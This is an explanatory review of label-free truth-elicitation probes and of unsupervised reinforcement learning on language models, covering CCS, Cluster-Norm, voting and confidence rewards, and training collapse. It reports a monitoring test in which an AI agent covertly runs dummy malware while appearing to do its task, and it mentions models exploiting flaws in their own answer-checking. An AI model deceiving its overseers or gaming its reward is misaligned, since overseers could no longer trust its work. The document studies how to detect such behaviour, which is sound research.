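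Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained a probe, then trained another that had to be perpendicular to it, and continued until he had twenty. On UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, average accuracy fell from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second, and fell only slightly over all twenty. Together with the high scores of his random probes, this suggested there are many "truth-like" directions and that finding the one that matches the model's beliefs could be hard.

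Collin Burns, one of the developers of CCS, replied that the twenty probes might all be making the same distinction. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will separate them. The probes' accuracies support this reply, since a probe that is right 92% of the time and one that is right 91% of the time must agree on at least 83% of the questions. They can't represent very different concepts on this data, although they might disagree on other kinds of questions. Roger also found that removing a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%.

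Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found the opposite combination, a low loss with almost no accuracy. They used the 30B version of Meta's original LLaMA and pairs of simple sentences such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows their results for three of the model's 60 layers.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain sentences | Average output, negated sentences |
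|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At layers 60 and 56, the probes learned to detect negation. They classified nearly every plain sentence as true and nearly every negated one as false, which satisfies both CCS losses. At layer 52, they learned a different feature unrelated to truth.

Subtracting the group averages almost entirely prevents a linear probe from using negation. The weighted sum of the activations then has the same average in both groups, so unless there are some extreme outliers, it can't be high for almost every plain sentence and low for almost every negated one. But the probes in the table were nonlinear, with a hidden layer of 100 neurons that could exploit other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann got accuracies between 50% and 57% with every setting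 they tried, but the negation result may depend on this more flexible kind of probe.

It is also unclear whether LLaMA represented the truth of the negated sentences in a usable form. Labelled probes trained on plain sentences reached 81–83% accuracy on new scientific facts but only 37–41% on negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised this to only 53–60%. These probes were tested on different kinds of sentences from those they were trained on, so their accuracy isn't an upper bound on what a labelled probe could achieve. Without a labelled probe trained on the same pairs as CCS, we can't tell whether CCS had low accuracy because another feature was more salient than truth or because the model barely represented truth.

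Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence couldn't isolate truth even in principle, and give "true and commonly believed" and "believed by most people" as possible rivals. The first is a poor rival for CCS because when a true statement isn't commonly believed, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for this property would then output 0 for both halves of the pair, and the consistency loss would penalize it. "Believed by most people" is a much more serious rival. It applies to exactly one half of the pair wherever most people accept one of the two answers, and it will usually coincide with truth on the questions that people can label.

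### How much the artificial setups matter

Film reviews that end in "Banana" are artificial, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, and they moved on to the Alice experiment for this reason. But because they assigned the words at random and changed nothing else in the reviews, they could attribute the change in the results to the added words and score every prediction against both features. Real datasets rarely allow such a clean comparison.

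Some of the results don't depend on a planted feature. The professor experiment compares ordinary prompts, although it shows sensitivity to wording without identifying a rival concept. In Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment, negation is part of how they built the contrast pairs, and they had tried to remove it. On T5-11B with the honest Alice, CCS did much better on companies than on other topics, where it was right only about 60% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues think the probe had mostly learned to tell companies from everything else. They had made half of the texts about companies, which probably helped it learn this distinction, but an uneven mix of topics is common in real data.

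These experiments can't show how often a real dataset contains a feature more salient than the intended one, because the researchers chose the competing features. In Alice's case, they repeated the opinion until it had an effect. Estimating the success rate of label-free methods would require a sample of realistic tasks with the competing features that naturally occur in them.

The 2023 experiments also used T5, Chinchilla and the first LLaMA, which are now several generations old. The one model with instruction training was the least affected by the distractions. Truth might be more salient in a stronger model, but so might a character's opinion, since both help to predict text. The problem remains in newer models. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues found no technique that performed reliably on their more realistic tests.

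## Tests with competing real features, unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

Most benchmarks have no feature that competes strongly with truth, about as many correct examples as incorrect ones, and an answer to every question. These properties make the task easier for label-free methods. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that each remove one of them, mostly using material more natural than "Banana" and "Shed".

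### The setting and the methods

The experiments imitate a user who has a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of a hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one. The user doesn't know which distracting features the hard examples contain, how many of those examples are correct, or which have a definite answer. The "hard" tasks used in the experiments are actually ones that people can check.

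The tests used the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1. Those with competing features and unbalanced maths data used the 8-billion-parameter model, those with unanswerable questions used the 70-billion-parameter model, and those with a set of computer commands used both. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

The prompting methods were zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting with random labels, and bootstrapping, with golden few-shot prompts as the ceiling. The probing methods were random probes, CCS and the principal-component method, with a labelled probe as the ceiling. Another probe relied on easy-to-hard generalization. It was trained on easy labelled examples, which were simple statements that one number is larger than another, in the hope that it would also work on hard ones.

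The label-free probes had some help from correct labels in choosing a layer and deciding which side meant "true". But the layer was the one that suited CCS on maths problems, so it may have been a poor choice for political statements.

### A professor's opinion, punctuation and tense

The maths test showed the model a school problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which was more correct. In one version, the prompt added, "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the number from one solution, chosen at random. In another, one solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In the last, one solution was in the past or future tense.

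The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points compared with the unmodified problems. Altering the punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and altering the tense changed it by at most 2.

A loss of 10 points is much milder than the effect on the film reviews. The professor is right half the time, so a method that always followed the professor would score 50%. Suppose a method's accuracy drops from 85% to 75% because it adopts the professor's answer on some problems and works as before on the others. It would then be following the professor on about 29% of problems, and correctness would still determine most of its labels.

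Some of this deference is also reasonable, because a professor's answer is normally good evidence and a model that can't solve a problem should give it some weight. Only the correct labels show that this professor is guessing. The test would be stricter if it used only problems the model solves reliably without the hint, since following the professor on those would clearly be a mistake.

### Asking for each concept in turn

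The other tests of competing features used concepts that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Canavan and colleagues used a version in which each statement had uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political stance. In one prompt, they claimed that the statement was "politically left-wing" and asked whether this was true or false. In the other, they made the same kind of claim about factual correctness.

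When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method returned labels that fitted leaning better than correctness. When it asked about correctness, the labels still fitted leaning better for every method except the ensembles of principal-component probes (described below).

The two prompts differed only in the question they asked about the same statements, so if the question determined which concept the methods found, the labels should have switched from one concept to the other. They mostly didn't. The success on political leaning therefore looks like a coincidence, since the question happened to be about the concept the methods would have returned anyway. Using only the leaning prompt would have misleadingly suggested that the methods follow instructions, while using only the correctness prompt might have suggested that they can't sort political statements at all.

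The reversed prompt doesn't show how accurately the model could have told true statements from false ones. PolitiFact's staff research each claim, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model had to answer from memory in one word. If its activations contain little information about which statements are true, almost any other feature could fit its labels better. The exception suggests that they do contain some information about truth, since the principal-component ensembles used the same activations and avoided sorting statements by political leaning.

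The easy-to-hard probe's failure on LIAR needs a different explanation from the others. CCS can pick up political leaning from unlabelled political statements, but this probe learned only from comparisons of numbers. If it still sorts statements by leaning, the direction that separates true from false comparisons probably also responds to politics. The model may represent statements from one side as more likely to be true. In that case, its concept of truth is mixed up with leaning, rather than just less salient than it, and better methods for finding that concept would reproduce the bias.

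Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, gives a clearer example of one concept outranking another. The prompts claimed either that a comment was toxic or that it was sexually explicit. Even when the prompts were about sexual explicitness, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation here, because language models can easily recognize sexually explicit language.

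The exceptions differed between the two datasets. The principal-component ensembles resisted the rival concept on LIAR but not on Civil Comments, and the opposite was true of bootstrapping. Without labels, a user could not tell which method to trust on a new task.

### Training data with few or no wrong examples

Someone who wants to catch rare misbehaviour by an AI system will mostly have examples of good behaviour. This should hurt CCS and the principal-component method, because subtracting the group averages also removes information about truth when most of the right answers are the same. By the earlier algebra, the variance due to truth falls to 4% of its value in balanced data if 99% of the right answers are the same, and to zero if all of them are.

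Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training data from 0% to 100% and tested whether each method still ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. Compared with training on balanced data, CCS and the principal-component method did much worse when every training solution was correct, as expected, but about as well or better when every solution was wrong.

The algebra can't explain this difference, because it treats "all correct" and "all wrong" alike. But it assumes that the model is certain of every answer. Suppose instead that $r_i$ is the model's degree of belief in solution $i$, from $-1$ for complete rejection to $1$ for complete acceptance. After the subtraction, the difference within a pair is

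$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = 2(r_i - \bar{r})\,t$$

If the model confidently classifies half of the wrong solutions as wrong and is uncertain about the rest, $r_i$ is $-1$ or $0$, and its variance is a quarter of that in the balanced case. A probe could then learn truth from the contrast between obvious errors and plausible ones. The model's judgments may vary less among correct solutions, so a probe trained only on those would have much less to learn from. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by checking whether a labelled probe's scores vary more among wrong solutions than among correct ones.

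The test with computer commands was closer to a real safety application. Each example was a sequence of ten bash commands (instructions typed into a terminal), written mostly by GPT-4o mini. In the safe sequences the model was honestly working on a task, while in the malicious ones it pretended to do so as it downloaded and ran dummy malware. The dataset contained 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and the test data.

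Canavan and colleagues trained on data that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe data, only the easy-to-hard probe got above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the larger model. The share of safe sequences can't affect this probe, because it never trains on them. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

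Training a probe on comparisons of numbers can remarkably teach it to detect malware, but a flaw in the dataset complicates this result. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. A method that recognized only the weaker model's commands and treated all other sequences alike would reach an AUROC of $0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79$, more than any label-free method reached on the unbalanced data. There is no particular reason to think that the easy-to-hard probe relied on this difference, and a model might even rate clumsy commands as more suspicious. Still, repeating the test on sequences without the weaker model's commands would make the probe's 0.87 easier to interpret.

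The label-free methods already did poorly on the commands when the data were balanced. In a forum post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues blame salient features such as length. This is consistent with the paper's appendix, which describes the safe and malicious sequences as similar in length, because a method that sorts by length will perform at chance if length is unrelated to safety. Scoring the predictions against length would show whether the methods sorted by it.

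Canavan and colleagues suggest balancing the data by labelling them roughly with a zero-shot prompt and then sampling equal numbers from each group, but they warn that this could run into the other problems. If the rough labels follow a feature more salient than truth, the new sample will be balanced for that feature instead.

### Questions without a right answer

A useful method should also give intermediate scores to claims that the model can't settle. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted high scores for correct solutions, low scores for incorrect ones and intermediate scores for the political claims. The labelled ceilings learned to score the political claims this way from either worked examples marked "indeterminate"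 or a training target of 0.5.

They call their measure relative confidence. If $G$ is the set of scores on maths and $P$ the set of scores on politics, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, it is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

The bottom line is the variance of all the scores when maths and politics count equally. Some invented cases show what the values mean:

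| Scores on the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All equal to the maths average | 100% |
| Same average as maths, half the spread | 80% |
| Same average and spread as maths | 50% |
| All identical, two standard deviations from the maths average | 33% |

Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). If the two averages are equal, a result below 60% means that the political scores, on topics such as gun rights, are more than 82% as spread out as the maths scores, and so nearly as decisive.

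A low value can also come from a gap between the two averages, as the table shows. CCS failed this way because it largely separated maths from politics, another case of a method returning the most conspicuous division in the data. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but was overconfident about politics. According to the forum post, it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. A mild leaning in the zero-shot labels may have grown stronger with each round.

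The wording of the task may be partly responsible. The prompt ended with "I think this claim is", and people complete that sentence with "true" when they agree with a political opinion. A model that imitates them isn't confusing opinions with facts, because nobody told it to reserve judgment on opinions. The intended behaviour was therefore partly unspecified, whereas the LIAR task asked for factual correctness.

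Political opinions are also an imperfect substitute for questions that are too difficult for a model to answer. A model trained on thousands of arguments about gun rights can easily produce a strong opinion. It may not lean either way on an obscure technical claim, so the claim's score might fall in the middle without any special training. The experiment shows that these methods don't detect when a claim is normative, but it is weaker evidence about hard factual questions.

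### Combining many probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested two repairs. One was to combine the scores of 128 or 256 probes, either random probes or the first principal components, in the hope that some would track truth even if the most prominent one didn't.

In the version without labels, each probe in turn labels the training data. If it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, it joins with a weight of 1, and otherwise with a weight of −1. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but there is no obvious reason why the ensemble should track truth. If most probes respond to political leaning, the ensemble will too.

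The other version weights each probe in proportion to $e^{\text{AUROC}/0.1}$, using its AUROC on the easy labelled task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one that performs at chance. But in an ensemble of 128 with one such probe and 127 at chance, the good one gets only 30% of the total weight. The probes' scores also differ in size, so probes along high-variance directions have more influence than their weights alone would give them. When Canavan and colleagues rescaled the scores to equal variance, the ensembles did worse on the maths problems with the professor's opinion.

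The second repair was to train one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard examples and a supervised loss on the labelled easy ones. The hard examples should favour concepts that matter for the hard task, and the easy labels should rule out concepts other than truth. The ensembles weighted by easy labels use the same idea.

These repairs sometimes helped, but none did so reliably. The best result was that the principal-component ensembles resisted political leaning on LIAR, but they did not resist toxicity on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, the principal-component ensemble weighted by easy labels ranked the maths solutions less well than it could have.

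An older project, from 2023, gave similarly modest results. A team from the research group EleutherAI and elsewhere developed a probe called VINC-S, which adds two terms to the principal-component objective. One rewards similar scores for paraphrases of a statement, and the other rewards a gap between labelled true and false examples. The team tested it on models they had fine-tuned to answer truthfully for one named character and make systematic errors for another. They fitted the probes on easy questions with the truthful character and tested them on harder questions with the untruthful one.

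Averaged over all layers, the best versions of VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648. A probe that used only the labels reached 0.63, and the principal-component method reached 0.611. The developers describe the project's empirical side as largely unsuccessful. Variance turned out to be important, although they had suspected that rewarding it was unprincipled, and the supervised term was no better. Together with the failure of rescaling, this suggests that variance carries some information about which directions matter, even though it often causes probes to find the wrong one.

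### Normalizing each cluster separately

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* tries to remove the distracting feature before any probe sees the activations. Its method, Cluster-Norm, first averages the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. In the notation used for the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\phi(x_i^+) + \phi(x_i^-)\right) = c_i + w_i b$$

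The answer word, truth and the combination of the added word with the answer all have opposite signs in the two halves of a pair, so averaging the halves cancels them. The features the halves share remain, including the added word's own direction $b$. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages, and if $b$ is large, it puts the "Banana" and "Shed" pairs in different clusters.

The method next normalizes the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster, subtracting each set's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In a cluster where every text ends in "Banana", the harmful combination is the same for every pair, so the subtraction removes it. Ignoring the rescaling, the difference within a pair is now $2(s_i - \bar{s}_c)\,t$, where $\bar{s}_c$ is the average right answer in that cluster, so truth is the only feature left for the probe to find.

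Its developers tested the method on film reviews with Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment.

| Added feature | Probe | Usual normalization | Cluster-Norm | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

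The gain with random words is large, and it also appeared on most of the other models that Cluster-Norm's developers tried. Alice's opinion was less of a distraction to begin with than in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. As the developers expected, Cluster-Norm made no difference when the prompt's wording changed the accuracy, because there was no separate feature to remove.

On the maths problems with a professor's opinion, Canavan and colleagues found that Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve either CCS or the principal-component method. A likely reason is that the problems don't form suitable clusters. The word "banana" is the same in every text that contains it, but the professor gives a different number each time, and the competing feature is whether that number matches the first or the second solution. Cluster-Norm can remove such a relation only if it shows up as a clear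 division in the averages.

The formula also requires the right answers to be balanced within every cluster as well as overall. If the answers about one topic are nearly all yes, the subtraction removes most of the information about truth for that topic. Cluster-Norm allows clusters of as few as five examples, which could easily all have the same answer. It is therefore a risky fix for data with few malicious examples, which are likely to have both distracting features and unbalanced answers.

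### Untested methods and unmeasured salience

Canavan and colleagues did not test any method that fine-tunes the model, and they used bootstrapping, which takes less compute, in place of ICM. Fine-tuning might change the results, but if the labels already follow political leaning, training on them would probably make the model follow it more consistently. They also acknowledge that mixing school maths with political opinions is unrealistic, and that the obvious difference between the two caused some methods' errors.

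A more basic problem is the circularity discussed earlier. They conclude that the professor's opinion is more salient than punctuation because it reduced accuracy more, and then use its greater salience to explain the reduction. The reasoning about toxicity and political leaning is circular in the same way.

The eigenvalue method of Schouten and Bloem, which needs no labels, comes closer to predicting the outcome. One direction's score, or eigenvalue, stood out on data where CCS worked reliably, while several directions had similar scores on data where different runs of CCS gave different results.

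Schouten and Bloem looked more closely at COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, such as whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. Over 30 runs with Llama 2, CCS had a median accuracy of 55% and a maximum of 68%. Two directions stood out, and their similar eigenvalues could be seen without checking any answers. When Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction, they found that it separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, such as dinner guests who "went hungry" from guests who "were gracious". Nobody had planted this feature in the data. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time.

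This warning works only when the competing features are about equally strong. If political leaning were far more prominent than truth, the eigenvalues would show one dominant direction, just as they do when truth is the most prominent feature. A user would have to read the examples or label a few of them to find out which concept the direction represented.

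## Reinforcement learning on the model's own judgments

A method that scores texts without labels can supply the reward for training a model to write better ones. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward usually comes from people's preferences or from comparing the answers with known ones. If it comes from the model's own judgments, training can reinforce the mistakes in those judgments.

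Developers can use the pretrained model to label pairs of answers, train a separate reward model on these labels, and use its scores as the reward. They can also compute the reward without labels, from the model's confidence while it writes an answer or from how many of its other answers agree with that answer.

### A Claude assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues trained a reward model in this way from Claude 4 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, where most of them work. They assembled 5,000 pairs of responses, each with a claim that one response was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. They used the fine-tuning version of ICM to label the claims with the pretrained model, then trained the reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then trained one assistant against each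 reward model on 250,000 episodes of maths, coding and instruction-following tasks.

The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were higher quality. It also learned faster than the other assistant, at 2.5 times the speed in two chat categories.

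Another Anthropic reward model, the one used for Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistants' responses to prompts from RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. No people compared the responses, and relying on a reward model could bias the result in either direction. If the Opus reward model was trained on similar human labels, it might favour the assistant trained on them. But if Claude models tend to favour a certain tone, the other assistant could score well on chat even if users didn't prefer its answers. A blind comparison by users would be more convincing.

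Wen and colleagues also tested the reward models on RewardBench pairs with known labels. With ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs, average accuracy was 0.69 for the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 for Claude 4 Sonnet. With 512 pairs, it was 0.63 and 0.74. On both models, 5,000 unlabelled pairs worked better than 512 human labels. Against 5,000 human labels, ICM was still slightly ahead on Haiku but behind on Sonnet.

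Most of the reward models were close to chance on two difficult test sets, Chat-hard and Math-debiased. Only Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels did much better, at 0.66. Wen and colleagues expect label-free methods to fall short where the model's existing abilities are the bottleneck. That seems plausible here, since 512 human labels weren't enough either, which suggests that the larger set taught Sonnet something new. It's also possible that Sonnet already had the relevant concept but some other concept of a good answer was more salient.

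The assistant trained without human labels nevertheless learned quickly on Chat-hard prompts. The test pairs may be harder to tell apart than the assistant's own answers early in training, which probably include some obviously bad ones.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards a model for being confident. Its reward for an answer $o$ to a question $q$ is the answer's self-certainty:

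$$u(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\left(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\right)$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $p$ is the model's prediction for the next token, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The reward is therefore high when the model strongly favours a few tokens at each step. Intuitor samples seven answers per problem and reinforces those with above-average self-certainty.

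*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards agreement among a model's own answers. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. An answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. The method is called "test-time" because it trains the model on the test questions themselves, without their correct answers.

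Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small pretrained model, on 7,500 maths problems to compare both rewards with a reward for correct answers. The table gives percentage accuracy on two maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks.

| Reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval-O (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
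| Most frequent answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Some of these gains probably come from the model learning to produce usable answers at all. A version half the size went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K with self-certainty as its only reward. It is very unlikely to have learned school maths from its own confidence, and Zhao and colleagues report that it initially produced repetitive text.

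Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a maths competition for strong school students. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. When they trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. They attribute this difference to the model's lack of prior knowledge about the harder problems.

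The AIME result is surprising because the vote was right on only 37% of the problems at first. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still correct, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the voted answer and rightly earned 0. But most rewards can be correct even when the model is rewarded only for a wrong answer. Suppose that 17 of 100 answers share one wrong result, 5 are right, and the other 78 are scattered among different wrong results. The vote picks the shared wrong result, so 78% of the rewards are correct, but every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer.

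### How voting sharpens a model's preferences

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens when a model keeps training on its own votes. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They start from a standard objective, which maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model for a fixed reward $r$ is

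$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With voting, $r$ is 1 for answers that match the majority and 0 for the rest. If $p$ is the current probability of the majority answer, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$.

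Take two questions with two possible answers each. The model is right 60% of the time on question A and 40% of the time on question B. Suppose that the vote always returns the more probable answer and that each update doubles its odds:

| Updates | Right on A | Right on B | Average accuracy | Agreement with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
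| 2 | 86% | 14% | 50% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |

The reward rises almost to its maximum without any change in average accuracy. With seven questions like A and three like B, accuracy would rise from 54% to 70%, the same accuracy a majority vote would have had before training.

He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 100%, assuming the majority never changes and every update makes real progress. They checked this by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per update. The leading answer started with between 7% and 15% of the samples and had at least 98.5% after 50 updates.

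In their proof, the penalty measures divergence from the current model at each update, so it doesn't accumulate. If the reference stayed at the original model, the objective in the example would be highest with 75% on A and 25% on B. A fixed reference could therefore limit sharpening, although in their experiments tuning the penalty only delayed the decline. They give a proof sketch for confidence rewards, but it doesn't cover self-certainty, so the claim that all these rewards sharpen the starting distribution rests partly on experiments.

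Real votes are also noisy. With three samples, the vote on question A is wrong 35% of the time. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push on the log-odds of the right answer in this case:

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the right answer, so the push is $+0.048$ on A and $-0.048$ on B. These are averages, and a few unlucky votes at the start could send A towards the wrong answer. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, found that sampling noise early in training often decides between two close answers. In one of their simulations, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Early luck is hard to undo. In their experiments with language models, once an answer had reached 95%, further training did not overturn it on any of 1,792 questions.

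More samples make the vote more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound which implies that, in this example, a vote of 201 samples returns the more probable answer at least 98% of the time. The vote is therefore right at least 98% of the time on A and wrong at least 98% of the time on B. The votes alone do not distinguish the two questions.

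### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer worked at least as well as rewarding it for matching the correct one. Later, its answers became more consistent but less accurate. They tried five label-free rewards with many settings, and performance eventually declined in nearly every case. Even the most stable setup collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

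The rewards failed in different ways. Using the product of all the token probabilities as the reward favours short answers, and the model's answers became too brief. Rewards based on average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, led to repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Performance declined more gradually with self-certainty and voting. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for four confidence rewards on programming tasks, with early gains followed by a risk of reinforcing incorrect solutions.

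Whether sharpening helps depends on how well confidence matches correctness. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time with an entropy reward, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong.

Sharpening the answers to each question separately doesn't explain why accuracy collapses, though. In the example with ten questions, accuracy rises to 70% and stays there. It could fall only if training on some questions damaged the answers to others. Dataset size may help explain the collapse, since in He and colleagues' experiments training was stable on 128 problems or fewer but collapsed on 512 or more.

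To explain this, Ding assumes that each problem has some parameters of its own and shares others, such as a general bias towards one answer. With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameters receive $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared ones receive a signal from every problem. A larger dataset therefore gives a shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In the version with three samples, a small bias grows among problems whose probabilities lie between about 21% and 79%, a range that includes both A and B.

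Ding tested this on a small network that compared the sums of two sets of digits. Runs never collapsed when the design prevented a general bias towards one answer, and adding such a bias back made collapse return. Predictions made from the network before training ranked the runs by risk fairly well but greatly underestimated how often they would collapse.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Shared parameters can also help. He et al. trained a model on six problems, one at a time, where the answer with the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model still went from wrong to right on two other problems.

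Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how this can happen when a model trains on many questions together. They estimate that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer, and the rest comes from other questions. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the effects of correct votes add up.

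To test this, they corrupted correct labels and measured the cosine similarity, corrected for sampling noise, between the resulting update and the update from correct labels. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the similarity at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that favoured short answers reduced it to 0.29, and flipping about 30% by that rule made the update point slightly away from the correct one. When the labels came from majority votes, the similarity was 1 within the margin of error on all five models tested.

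Question B therefore won't necessarily fall to 0% when the model trains on many other questions. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66. After 20 steps of voting-based training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. This also helps explain how Zuo and colleagues' models could become more accurate than their initial majority votes.

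Training on correct answers still worked better than training on votes. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on votes, and to 84.5% after training on correct answers. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for a short time, so their results don't rule out a later collapse. They also expect voting to fail where many questions involve the same misconception, because the resulting errors would reinforce one another.

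### The collapse step

He et al. use the collapse to test whether a model is worth training further. They train the model briefly on majority votes and record the collapse step, the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Among seven models, those that collapsed later generally gained more from a full training run with correct answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between the model's accuracy with one attempt and with 256. Finding the collapse step also took 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full runs.

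The correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models, since three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195. He and colleagues also define the measure by comparing the rewards with those that correct answers would give, so it requires correct answers, although they write that it does not. A developer without correct answers would need another sign of collapse, such as a model giving the same answer to every problem.

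The collapse step avoids the circularity that affects some measures of salience, because it uses a label-free run to predict the result of training with correct answers, and that prediction could be wrong.

### Rewards from checking answers

He and colleagues think rewards from verification can scale further. A compiler or a proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the model improves, and checking a solution is often much easier than finding one.

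Their own experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Small Qwen models wrote solutions and then judged them using a separate checking prompt. The accuracy of these judgments dropped around step 200, as the models began to exploit errors in the checking, but later recovered. The models' real performance kept rising, and they did much better than with an entropy reward.

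The judgments came from the model itself, although He and colleagues group this method with external rewards. The method probably worked because the arithmetic was easy enough for the model to check reliably. Even so, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-trained version succeeded with both.

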